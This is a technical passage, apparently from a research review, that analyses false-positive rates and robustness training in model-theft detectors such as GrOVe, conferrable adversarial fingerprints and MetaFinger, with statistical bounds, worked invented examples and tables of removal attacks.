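| PubMed | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 0.7% | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns convert the rates into numbers of models, assuming that the second test had 405 verdicts per graph, as the original did. Waheed and colleagues report that the retrained detector "achieves a lower FPR". The average over the six graphs did fall, from 0.97% to 0.35%, but PubMed's rate more than tripled.

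None of the changes in false-positive rate on individual graphs is conclusive. Amazon's original interval runs from 0.5% to 6.3%, so the basic detector could easily have produced the later rate of 1.4%. ACM's original interval reaches down to zero. PubMed's new rate lies outside its old interval, but the difference is about two models, and Waheed and colleagues give no intervals for the rates after the repair. Three graphs had no false positives before the repair and still had none after it, which is mildly reassuring.

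Taken together, the results suggest more strongly that false accusations fell, from about 24 before training on pruned copies to nine after, out of 2,430 verdicts each time. But the verdicts may be correlated, because each detector judges 27 independent models, and if its perceptron has drawn a poor boundary, several of them may fall on the wrong side at once. The evidence is good enough to reject a large increase in GrOVe's false accusations on these graphs, but not to conclude that the training reduced them.

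### Did the pruned copies cause the fall?

Even if the fall in FPR is real, the pruned copies may not have caused it. GrOVe's basic set-up has three independent models per victim, one for each architecture. When Waheed and colleagues describe what the version with pruned copies requires, they count six, two for each architecture. More independent models could lower the FPR on their own, since a larger set is more likely to include one that resembles the victim.

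In their slides, Waheed and colleagues classify nine of 54 pairs of models trained on the same data as only "partially separable" in two-dimensional plots. If one independent model in six partly overlaps with the victim, a set of three contains at least one such model 42% of the time, and a set of six 67% of the time. The second perceptron would therefore be more likely to have trained on a difficult negative example.

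It is unclear whether the six models were already in use when Waheed and colleagues measured the lower FPR. Their account of the repair mentions only the added pruned copies and otherwise "the same experimental setup", which implies three. The two versions of the paper offer a further clue. The earlier version already contains the rates of 1.4% and 0.7%, but it gives shorter times for building the detector. For victims with the GAT architecture, the times in seconds are:

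| Graph | Earlier version | Final version | Difference | Time to train one model of each architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 1,928 | 2,985 | 1,057 | 1,028 |
| Amazon | 2,212 | 3,312 | 1,100 | 1,088 |
| CiteSeer | 2,214 | 3,312 | 1,098 | 1,095 |
| CoAuthor | 7,451 | 10,562 | 3,111 | 3,099 |
| DBLP | 2,878 | 4,182 | 1,304 | 1,268 |
| PubMed | 2,778 | 3,961 | 1,183 | 1,227 |

The difference is almost exactly the time needed to train three more independent models. The same holds for the other two architectures, to within about 5%. The confidence intervals are identical in both versions for all 18 combinations of graph and architecture, which would be very unlikely if Waheed and colleagues had repeated the timing runs. They seem to have added the training time for three models to their existing measurements.

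The detector behind the lower FPR may have used only three independent models, with the other three added to the account later. In that case, extra negative examples cannot explain the drop. But if the detector used all six from the start and the earlier table omitted three, the extra examples could explain the whole drop. The first reading fits the description of the repair better, but neither version of the paper settles the question.

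Adding the pruned copies also changed the balance of the examples. In the basic set-up, "not similar" examples outnumbered "similar" ones by three to two. With the pruned copies, Amazon would have 7,650 "similar" examples and either 2,295 or 4,590 "not similar" ones, depending on the number of independent models. A classifier trained mostly on one class tends to favour that class in unclear cases, so this change should have produced more false accusations, yet the FPR was lower. Retraining may also have changed the layer size or activation function, since cross-validation selects these again for each set of examples.

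A small experiment could separate these influences, but Waheed and colleagues don't report one. It would involve training four detectors for each victim, one for each combination of three or six independent models with or without pruned copies, and running them all on the same test models.

They also describe pruning only the copies. The FPR after the repair therefore applies to unpruned independent models, and it may not hold for an independent model that its developer has pruned to fit on a phone. As pruning shrinks a model's embeddings towards zero, each squared difference approaches the square of the corresponding number in the victim's embedding, whether or not the model is a copy. A perceptron trained to detect heavily pruned copies might not reliably distinguish them from heavily pruned independent models.

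### What the detector costs to build

Pruned copies add almost no time, because zeroing weights needs no training and the verifier only has to run the verification graph through each copy. Training the independent models takes most of the time. If each takes as long to train as a victim of the same architecture, six of them account for about two-thirds of the 3,312 seconds on Amazon.

The total time was between 48 minutes and just under three hours per victim. Waheed and colleagues trained the models one after another on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a verifier could save time by training them in parallel. The perceptron took less than 100 seconds to train on ACM, the smallest graph, and 1,561 to 2,103 seconds on CoAuthor, the largest.

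These times are short because the victims are small. Building the detector still takes eight to twelve times as long as training the victim. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) criticizes fingerprinting methods for needing extra reference models, calling this impractical for large-scale use. Its own method instead compares the two models' outputs on selected nodes near the victim's decision boundary. Waheed and colleagues had already argued that most models will never be the subject of a dispute, so the verifier would rarely need to build a detector. That is a fair answer for graph networks that train in minutes, but nobody could build six independent counterparts of a model that takes months to train in order to settle one dispute.

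### Would the repair work for other evasions?

Because training on pruned copies restored detection, Waheed and colleagues conjecture that the same approach can make GrOVe robust against future evasion techniques. Their evidence comes from pruning alone, since it was the only one of the four alterations they tried that defeated the basic detector and so the only one that tested the repair.

Pruning was also a favourable case for training on modified copies. The verifier knew about the technique, could reproduce it in seconds, and could cover the relevant range with four pruning ratios. The pruned copies also still differed from independent models in a way that a small perceptron could learn. A new evasion might not meet all of these conditions. If its copies had embeddings no closer to the victim's than those of independent models, more examples would not help, and labelling them "similar"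 would train the perceptron to flag independent models as copies.

Another approach is to compare a property that pruning disturbs less, so that the detector doesn't need pruned examples at all. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti do this in CopyCop. They search for inputs at which a small nudge to a node's features, in a particular direction, leaves the victim's embedding almost unchanged. A copy should be insensitive to the same nudges, whereas an independent model should respond to them much as it does to any others. For each nudge, CopyCop measures the relative change in the suspect's embedding h:

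q = ‖h after the nudge − h‖ / ‖h‖

CopyCop then divides the average q for the special nudges by the average q for random ones. A low ratio indicates a copy. If pruning multiplies all of a model's embeddings by 0.64, that factor cancels out of q's numerator and denominator, so the shrinkage that badly distorts GrOVe's squared differences does not affect CopyCop's score.

In a test on five graphs, CopyCop's AUC stayed stable up to a pruning ratio of 0.4 and then declined gradually. For copies with the GIN architecture, it was stable even at 0.7. It also stayed stable when Nandakumar and Chakrabarti fine-tuned copies on a small labelled dataset. They report these results as a share of the AUC for unmodified copies, so the figures measure how much AUC CopyCop keeps, but not how many pruned copies it would miss at a given threshold. Comparing CopyCop directly with the retrained GrOVe would require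 both detectors' error rates on the same pruned copies.

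## Why robustness training can raise or lower false positives

After Waheed and colleagues added pruned copies to GrOVe's training examples, its measured false positive rate fell on two graphs, rose on one and stayed at zero on three. Statistical theory allows for both increases and decreases. The sum of the false positive and false negative rates has a theoretical minimum, and training a detector to catch more kinds of modified copy can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged. But a detector trained on a handful of models probably starts well above its minimum, so both rates can still fall.

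### The smallest possible sum of errors

Suppose that independent models produce outputs with the distribution P, and that copies of one kind produce outputs with the distribution Q. An output here means everything the detector receives about one suspect, such as its embeddings for the whole verification graph. Any detector then amounts to a set A of outputs that it labels "copy". Its FPR is P(A) and its FNR is 1 − Q(A), so

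FPR + FNR = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

The sum is smallest when the gap between Q(A) and P(A) is largest. Statisticians call the largest possible gap the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the output distributions of copies and independent models is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No detector can bring FPR + FNR below 1 − TV. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, prove that a detector reaches this minimum if it flags every output that a copy is at least as likely to produce as an independent model.

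Take an invented detector that sees only whether a suspect's similarity to the victim is low, medium or high:

| Similarity | Independent models | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| High | 5% | 80% |

The total variation distance is ½ (0.75 + 0 + 0.75) = 0.75, so the errors must add up to at least 25%. Flagging only high similarity gives an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%. Flagging medium similarity as well gives an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%. Both rules reach the 25% minimum, but a developer facing an accusation would tolerate only the first. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (Kim, 2026) gives the general bound: if the FPR may not exceed α, the FNR is at least 1 − α − TV. This bound constrains only the sum of the two errors.

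A real detector can be far above the floor. GrOVe reduces the embeddings to squared differences, then to votes, then to the share of similar nodes. Each step can discard information about whether the suspect is a copy, and none can add any.

### The worst mix of modifications

A copier can choose among several modifications, and may choose at random. The detector then faces a mixture of modified copies, with share λ₁ altered in one way, λ₂ in another and so on. The best achievable result against a copier who makes the worst choice is

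min over detectors of (FPR + highest FNR) = 1 − min over λ of TV(P, Σ λₘQₘ)

The mixture closest to the independent models sets the floor. A detector's FNR against a mixture of modifications is an average of its FNRs against each one, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, and every mixture therefore gives a valid floor. Some detector also reaches the highest of these floors, though this is harder to prove. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) traces the result to Lucien Le Cam and a 1955 paper by Kraft. The result holds in this form for any finite list of modifications, and the 2026 paper gives a version for unrestricted sets. If there are also several kinds of independent model, P ranges over mixtures too.

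Adding a modification to the list widens the search for the mixture of modified copies closest to independent models. The closest mixture is then at least as close as before, so an ideal detector never performs better when it has more kinds of copy to catch.

Training on a collection of variants approximates this worst case, because a classifier trained on independent models and a mixture of copies learns roughly the best detector against that mixture. If the mixture contains the worst-case share of each variant, that detector is also close to the best one for the worst case. Usually, nobody has chosen the shares for this purpose. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains the difference for medical data, where patients fall into groups by which tests their doctors ordered. Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data, while group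 distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group.

Finding the right shares takes repeated adjustment. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a problem that corresponds to several kinds of independent model and one kind of copy. The algorithm raises the weight of any kind that the current test flags too often, recomputes the test and repeats. The same idea would work for several kinds of copy. GrOVe's training set apparently gives equal weight to each of its five pruning levels, and Waheed and colleagues do not report adjusting these weights.

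Giving difficult examples more weight in training does not always help. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) trained detectors for malicious software packages, using some packages altered to escape detection. Performance improved with some altered packages in the training set but dropped with too many, and the final detectors used 20% of those available.

Even with ideal shares of each variant, the approximation can fail if the copier uses a modification missing from the training set, because no mixture of the training variants may resemble it. It can also fail if the classifier is too simple or has too few examples to learn from. Another mismatch in GrOVe is that its perceptron learns to classify nodes, while the errors that matter are wrong verdicts on whole models.

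### When pruned copies are harder to tell apart

An invented example shows how much a broader definition of a copy can raise the false-positive rate. Each suspect model gets one similarity score, x. Within each group, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for independent models, 4 for plain copies and 2 for pruned copies.

A detector trained on plain copies would put its threshold at 2, halfway between independent models and plain copies. It would wrongly flag 2.3% of independent models and miss 2.3% of plain copies, but it would also miss 50% of pruned copies. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces the share of pruned copies missed to 15.9%, but the detector then wrongly flags the same share of independent models, about seven times as many as before.

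No other way of using the same score would avoid this. The total variation distance between bell curves centred on 0 and 2 is 68.3%, so the FPR and the FNR for pruned copies must add up to at least 31.7%. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses a standard consequence of this bound, that the larger of the two error rates is at least half the minimum sum. Here that is 15.9%, which the threshold of 1 achieves.

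The worst mixture in this example consists entirely of pruned copies, because adding plain ones only makes the mixture easier to detect. A training set with other shares leads to a compromise. With unlimited examples and as many independent models as copies, the best thresholds are:

| Share of pruned copies among the training copies | Threshold | FPR | Plain copies missed | Pruned copies missed |
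|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 1.84 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 43.5% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 9.2% | 0.4% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Adding a few pruned copies to the training set barely changes the detector. Whenever the detector catches more pruned copies, it also wrongly flags more independent models, because x is its only input.

### When the detector can use something new

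Each suspect now gets another score, y, which also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the random variation in x. Independent models are centred on (0, 0), plain copies on (4, 0) and pruned copies on (2, 3). Using y doesn't help a detector trained only on independent models and plain copies, because y has the same distribution in both groups. The best boundary is still x = 2, and the detector still misses half of the pruned copies.

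Training on pruned copies reveals that y is informative. The straight boundary that treats all three groups equally is

3x + 2y = 6

Each group's centre is 6/√13 ≈ 1.66 from this line, so each group has an error rate of about 4.8%. The FPR has roughly doubled from 2.3%, but it is still much lower than the 15.9% that the same protection required with x alone. Moving the line outward can bring the FPR back to 2.3%, with an FNR of 9.2% for both plain and pruned copies.

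A curved boundary might do a little better than the straight line, for which the FPR and the worst FNR add up to 9.6%. But no boundary can bring that sum below 7.1%, because the centres of the independent models and the pruned copies are √13 ≈ 3.61 apart.

Whether the detector has learned something about copying depends on what y measures. If pruning raises y in any model, copied or not, then pruned independent models are centred on (0, 3). The line 3x + 2y = 6 passes through that point, so the retrained detector would flag half of them as copies, compared with 2.3% under the old boundary, x = 2. A test on unpruned independent models would give an FPR of 4.8% and miss this problem.

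Adding pruned independent models to the training set as negative examples would correct the mistake but remove most of the benefit. Pruned independent models and pruned copies differ only in x, by 2, so the floor would return to 31.7%. GrOVe's tests apparently included no pruned independent models, so its perceptron may have partly learned to recognize pruning.

### Why the measured rate can fall

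In both invented examples, the FPR rose because the original boundary was already the best for plain copies. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a general version. If a classifier has the lowest possible average error over several groups, any second classifier with different error rates must do worse on at least one group. Otherwise the second classifier's average error would be below the minimum.

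If a detector already separates independent models from plain copies optimally, retraining cannot lower its false positive rate without raising its false negative rate on plain copies. After retraining, GrOVe's average false positive rate fell, but it still caught every plain copy. Either the original perceptron was not optimal or the apparent improvement was due to chance, and both are plausible for a detector trained on five models.

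Suppose a detector uses only x and sets its threshold halfway between the average score of three independent models and the average of two plain copies. The ideal threshold is 2, but the averages are noisy, so the actual threshold has a standard deviation of 0.46. In 23% of cases, it falls below 1.66, which puts the FPR above 4.8% before retraining. If retraining then produced the ideal boundary for all three groups, the FPR would fall even though the detection task had become harder. The retrained boundary would also vary by chance, so the FPR might rise on another victim.

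The extra examples can also act as regularization, which is anything that discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. If both example copies happen to share a quirk in one coordinate of their embeddings, a perceptron may treat the quirk as a sign of copying and wrongly flag an independent model that has it too. Pruning disturbs individual coordinates, so training on pruned copies encourages the perceptron to rely on patterns spread across many coordinates.

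Class balance, the ratio of independent examples to copies, has a more predictable effect. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, show that the classifier with the fewest errors overall flags a case when

(probability of the output for a copy) / (probability for an independent model) > π₀/π₁

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of independent models and copies in the data. (Their own categories are types of social-media post.) For bell curves centred on 0 and 4, this puts the threshold at 2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/4. GrOVe had three independent models to two copies before retraining, and three or six to ten versions of copies afterwards. Applying those ratios to the invented scores, and ignoring the effect of pruning on them, gives:

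| Independent models : copies | Threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 2 | 2.10 | 1.8% |
| 3 : 10 | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| 6 : 10 | 1.87 | 3.1% |

Adding modified copies to the training data makes the detector more likely to flag a model as stolen, and adding independent models partly reverses this. The effect of changing the training data can be much larger when the two classes overlap more. For example, Xia and colleagues classified posts on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors had deleted many reports of real strikes. Five standard classifiers trained on the remaining posts misclassified between 66.7% and 100% of the real strike reports.

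A verifier can also train an independent model specifically to resemble the victim, instead of relying on a larger set of models to include one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Holmes*, a detector for image models. Their independent model starts from the same publicly or commercially available base model as the victim and trains on much of the same data, leaving out the examples that the victim learned best. The detector must classify this model as independent.

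Retraining can greatly improve a detector whose error rates are far above the lowest it could achieve. *Droid* (2025) retrained M4, a detector of AI-written computer code, on a broader collection of code. M4's FPR on human-written code fell from 60% to 9%, while its miss rate on machine-written code altered to escape detection rose from 27% to 33%. The sum of the two error rates fell from 87% to 42%, so M4 must have become better at telling human-written from machine-written code, rather than only changing its threshold.

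### What a small test can prove

A measured fall in the FPR is convincing only if the test was large enough to detect it. For each victim, Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on 27 independent models. A detector with a true FPR of p clears all n models in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would do so at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

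For n = 27, the formula gives a bound of 10.5%. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same formula for a statistical experiment with 60 error-free runs, where the bound is 4.9%. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) describes a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n, or 11.1% for 27 models.

For the graphs with no false positives, Waheed and colleagues report an FPR of "0.000 ± 0.000". The second zero means only that their repeated measurements agreed. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, describes an exact alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the probability of each possible count and so has a nonzero width even when the count is zero.

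How tight the bound is for GrOVe depends on what counts as a separate test:

| What counts as a separate test | n | 95% upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Each architecture, for one victim | 3 | 63.2% |
| Each independent model, for one victim | 27 | 10.5% |
| Each independent model, for all three victims on a graph | 81 | 3.6% |
| Each verdict, over five runs | 405 | 0.7% |

The lowest bound would be right if all 405 verdicts were unrelated, and the highest if models with the same architecture always received the same verdict. GrOVe is somewhere between the two, and 10.5% is a reasonable figure for a developer accused of copying one particular victim. None of the bounds covers kinds of independent models that the test left out.

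Comparing two detectors' false-positive rates takes many more models than showing that one detector's rate is fairly low. On Amazon, GrOVe's rate appeared to fall from 3.4% to 1.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a verifier would need about 900 independent models for each detector. Running both detectors on the same models could reduce this number, because the comparison would then depend on the few models that they judge differently.

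### From error rates to false accusations

If a share π of suspects are copies, the share of accusations that are correct is

π(1 − FNR) / (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR)

GrOVe had an FPR of 1.4% on Amazon after retraining. If an owner screened 1,000 suspects, of which 10 were copies, a detector with that FPR would wrongly flag about 14 of the 990 independent models. Even if it caught all 10 copies, most of the 24 flagged models would be independent. If 500 of the suspects were copies and it caught them all, only 7 of the 507 flagged models would be independent. The 10.5% upper bound is much more worrying, because at that rate the detector would wrongly flag about 104 of the 990 independent models in the first case.

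The same arithmetic also applies to robustness training. If 2 of the 10 copies in the example with invented scores are pruned and 8 are plain, a detector that uses x alone catches 0.9 more copies on average when its threshold moves from 2 to 1, but it wrongly flags about 134 more developers. A detector that uses both x and y catches 0.7 more copies with the retrained boundary, but wrongly flags 25 more developers. Neither change looks worthwhile for mass screening.

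In disputes where the owner already has good evidence, suspects are more likely to be copies. If half of them are, and most copiers prune the stolen model, the retrained detector prevents many more missed copies than it causes false accusations. Training on modified copies is therefore easier to justify for a verifier who handles a few well-founded claims than for an owner who scans every model on the market.

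### Fixing the false-positive rate first

A verifier can first set the highest FPR it will accept, so that the rate isn't left to chance and class balance. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Finite Sample Bounds for Composite Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states it for groups that contain several kinds of case: the false-positive limit must hold for every permitted kind of innocent case, and within that limit the test should miss as few guilty cases as possible.

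A threshold chosen to flag no more than, say, 5% of a sample of independent models can have a true false positive rate (FPR) above 5%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets from bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and picked such a threshold for each. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR above 5%, because a sample is as likely to underestimate the FPR as to overestimate it. Cross-validation did not help.

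Their solution builds in a safety margin. For a model-theft detector, it would work like this:

1. The verifier chooses the highest acceptable FPR, α, and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it.
2. It trains the detector on any mix of modified copies and on some of the independent models, and holds back n other independent models.
3. It runs the detector on the n held-back models and sorts their scores from lowest to highest.
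4. It sets the threshold at the k-th score, where k is the smallest number for which the following holds:

   Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n−j) ≤ δ

5. It leaves the threshold alone, and measures the FNR separately for each modification on copies that the detector has not seen.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With α and δ both at 5% and 100 held-back models, k is 99, so the verifier accuses a suspect only if its score is above the second-highest score among the held-back models. That threshold would flag one of the 100, not five.

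The method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) held-back models, which is 59 when α and δ are both 5%. Lowering α, the FPR limit, to 1% raises the minimum to 299. GrOVe's 27 test models would be too few for a 5% limit, even if the verifier set the threshold at the highest of their scores. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the procedure with α and δ both set to 10% by default. Those settings require 22 models, so GrOVe's 27 would be enough.

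GrOVe instead uses a fixed threshold of 50% similar nodes. Its verifier could keep the perceptron and calibrate this threshold, using each model's share of similar nodes as its score. Training 59 more independent models on Amazon would take about six hours on the machine that Waheed and colleagues used, if each took as long as a victim model. The 765 nodes in Amazon's verification graph cannot replace these models, because the guarantee assumes separate draws.

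Calibration removes the direct effect of class balance because the ratio between classes in the training data no longer determines the threshold. When Xia and colleagues applied the method to the strike posts with a limit of 20%, the same five types of classifier misclassified 15.3% to 19.6% of the real strike reports.

But the limit holds only for suspects that resemble the held-back models. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calibrated a detector of manipulated images to an FPR of 5% on clean images, then added random noise to harmless images. The FPR stayed near 5% with slight noise but rose to 17.5% with heavy noise. A verifier who expects pruned independent models, or models with unfamiliar architectures, should hold back enough of each kind to calibrate a separate threshold for it, then use the highest threshold.

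Once the FPR is fixed, the FNRs show what robustness training has gained and lost. For the invented scores, with unpruned independent models, they are:

| FPR | Detector | Plain copies missed | Pruned copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Trained on plain copies | 0.9% | 36.1% |
| 5% | Trained on plain and pruned copies | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 1% | Trained on plain copies | 4.7% | 62.8% |
| 1% | Trained on plain and pruned copies | 15.8% | 15.8% |

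At both settings, a detector trained on pruned copies misses far fewer of them but more plain copies. At an FPR of 1%, the retrained detector misses more than three times as many plain copies as the original. A single FNR averaged over all copies would hide this tradeoff, and it would change with the proportion of pruned copies in the test set.

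## Detectors trained on larger collections of altered models

GrOVe tests suspect models on an ordinary sample of nodes. Some other detectors use test inputs adjusted until copies and independent models respond differently. Researchers have trained such detectors on dozens of models, compared with five for GrOVe's basic version, and tested them against more kinds of modification. Several of these tests include copies altered in ways the detector wasn't trained on.

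### Inputs on which copies share the victim's mistake

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Some adversarial examples also fool models trained separately. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for examples that fool the victim and its copies but not independent models, and called them conferrable. A copy also learns the victim's mistakes, so it might inherit weaknesses that an independent model lacks.

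For a changed input x and a wrong class t, let T(S) be the share of copies that answer t and T(R) the share of independent models that do. The conferrability score is

Confer(x, t) = T(S) · (1 − T(R))

The score is 1 if every copy outputs t and no independent model does, and 0 if no copy outputs t or every independent model does.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method works like this:

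1. The owner trains 18 copies on images labelled by the victim, and 18 independent models on the true labels.
2. The owner takes an ordinary image x₀ and searches for a change δ that makes it conferrable. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε.
3. The owner keeps the changed image only if its score on the 36 local models is at least 0.95.
4. To judge a suspect, the owner sends it the images and counts how often it gives the victim's answer. If this agreement is above a threshold, the suspect counts as a copy.

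The score counts yes-or-no answers, so an optimizer cannot improve it in small steps. Lukas and colleagues therefore replace the two shares with the average class probabilities of the copies, Surr(x), and of the independent models, Ref(x). With V for the victim, x′ for the changed image and H for cross-entropy, which is low when two predictions agree, the search minimizes

E(x′) = softmax( Surr(x′) · (1 − Ref(x′)) )

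loss = H(1, max over t of E(x′)ₜ) − H(V(x₀), V(x′)) + H(V(x′), Surr(x′))

The first term favours images that score highly for some class. The second favours images that change the victim's original prediction, and the third favours images that make the copies match the victim's new prediction.

The filter in step 3 is stricter than it looks. With 18 models on each side, a single exception gives a score of at most 17/18, or 0.944, so every image that passes must separate all 36 local models perfectly. New models were much harder to separate. On five copies and five independent models that had played no part in the search, Lukas and colleagues measured:

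| Limit ε | Agreement of copies | Agreement of independent models | Mean conferrability | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 | 87% |

Scores on the 36 local models were nearly perfect, so the search had overfitted by finding images that exploit peculiarities of those networks. Lukas and colleagues conclude that the search could benefit from a larger collection of models.

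### Robustness against uniqueness

The table also shows the trade-off between missed copies and false accusations. Raising ε moves each image farther across the victim's decision boundary, so a copy with a slightly different boundary is more likely to give the image the same label as the victim. But independent models also become more likely to match the victim's label, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 43 points to 23.

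Even at a small ε of 0.025, independent models gave the victim's wrong answer on more than half of the images, whereas random guessing would match it 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the wrong class tends to resemble the right one. Any model that misclassifies a cat, for example, will probably call it a dog.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, express the same trade-off as an inequality. Their method, AnaFP, finds the smallest change δ that takes an image across the victim's boundary and then stretches it by a factor τ, which must satisfy

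1 + 2e / (g‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

Here e is the largest shift any modification causes in the victim's class scores, and g is how steeply the difference between the victim's scores for the two classes changes at the boundary. For independent models, m is the smallest lead the correct class has on the original image, and L is how fast their scores can change as the image changes. A modified copy might return to the original answer below the lower limit, and an independent model might also cross its own boundary above the upper limit.

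In an invented example, ‖δ‖ = 1, g = 4, m = 8 and L = 2, which gives an upper limit of 2. If modifications shift the scores by at most 1, the lower limit is 1.5, and any τ between 1.5 and 2 works. If the owner adds a harsher modification that shifts the scores by 2.5, the lower limit rises to 2.25, so no τ works and AnaFP discards the image.

A new modification can only raise e, and a new independent model can only lower m or raise L, so a more varied collection leaves fewer usable images. AnaFP keeps more images by using quantiles instead of the most extreme values, but some models in the collection may then violate the limits.

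### Which altered copies escaped

Lukas and colleagues ran an unusually wide set of removal attacks. The victim was a ResNet20, a 20-layer image network with 89.30% accuracy. An attack succeeded only if the copy escaped detection and kept at least 85.55% accuracy. CINIC, which appears in several rows, adds downsized images from the larger ImageNet collection to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

| Modification or attack | Accuracy of the copy | Fingerprint survived? |
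|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 89.59% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 89.57% | Yes |
| Resetting the last layer and training only that | 87.90% | Yes |
| Resetting the last layer and training all layers | 87.25% | Yes |
| Pruning 70% of weights | 88.00% | Yes |
| Pruning 80% of weights | 86.97% | Yes |
| Pruning 90% of weights | 83.36% | Attack failed on accuracy |
| Retraining on the victim's labels, ResNet20 | 89.22% | Yes |
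| The same, DenseNet | 90.88% | Yes |
| The same, VGG16 | 90.91% | Yes |
| The same, VGG19 | 90.05% | Yes |
| The same, with CINIC images | 87.06% | Yes |
| Extraction attack of Jagielski and others | 88.74% | Yes |
| Extraction attack of Papernot and others | 87.34% | Yes |
| Knockoff extraction attack | 84.55% | Yes |
| Transfer learning with CINIC images | 88.15% | Yes |
| Transfer learning with CIFAR-10 images | 89.59% | No |
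| Adversarial training from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 89.75% | No |
| Adversarial training from scratch, CINIC | 88.15% | No |
| Retraining with 50% true labels | 89.54% | Yes |
| Retraining with 60%, 70% or 80% true labels | 89.13%, 89.43%, 89.33% | Not reliably |

They also tried training copies with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, but those copies were only about 76% accurate.

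All 18 local copies were ResNet20 networks retrained on the victim's labels. None had been fine-tuned or pruned, but the fingerprint survived both modifications. This is probably because retraining from scratch changes a network more than fine-tuning or pruning does, so images that still work on a retrained copy tend to work on a mildly altered one. If so, the harshest modification in a training collection matters more than the number of mild ones.

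Adversarial training was the most effective way to evade detection. It adds adversarial examples to the training data, which teaches the copy to ignore small changes to an image, including those that make up the fingerprint. At ε = 0.025, these copies agreed with the victim on only 15% of the images, well below the 75% threshold. Independent models agreed with the victim on more than half, so a threshold low enough to catch the adversarially trained copies would also flag independent models. Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarial training in the search for conferrable images, but they did not test this.

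In the transfer-learning attack, the copier started with a model pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it using the victim's labels. The copy exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues suspect that so few updates gave it little chance to pick up the victim's weaknesses.

A second experiment used 100 ImageNet classes and a more varied local collection of 14 copies and 15 independent models, with ε at 0.15. Copies agreed with the victim on 76% to 100% of the images and independent models on 34% to 61%, so a threshold could still separate them. But the 87% threshold from CIFAR-10 would have missed two copies. Agreement also depended on architecture, with VGG19 the lowest among both the copies and the independent models.

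The paper's main result is an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint made of inputs near the decision boundary. IPGuard's inputs fooled 17.61% of copies and 16.29% of independent models, so they barely distinguished the two. The AUC of 1.0 was measured on at most ten unseen models of each kind, and all the copies were retrained. Even if none of ten independent models is flagged, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 26%.

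### Making more models out of a few

Training more models is the obvious remedy for overfitting, but an expensive one. Yang, Wang and Wang, in *MetaFinger* (2022), make extra models by adding random noise to the weights of a trained network and then fine-tuning it. They do this to the victim, which yields modified copies, and to each independent model. MetaFinger then adjusts a set of images X to minimize

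(1/k) · Σ KL( a(X), pᵢ(X) ) − λ · (1/k) · Σ KL( a(X), nᵢ(X) )

where a and the pᵢ are modified copies, the nᵢ are independent models, and KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Only the images learn. The final check is a simple count of matching answers, as in the method of Lukas and colleagues.

Six independent models with five noisy variants each were enough to produce a gap of 93 points between the agreement of copies and that of independent models, while even 15 independent models gave poor results without the variants. The training used only ResNets, but independent models with other architectures agreed on just 4% to 12% of the images.

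This gap is far wider than the one on conferrable images, but MetaFinger was tested on an easier task. Its test copies were all made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise to the victim's own weights, and none by extraction. The noise test also used the same kind of alteration as the training.

### Training the inputs and the classifier together

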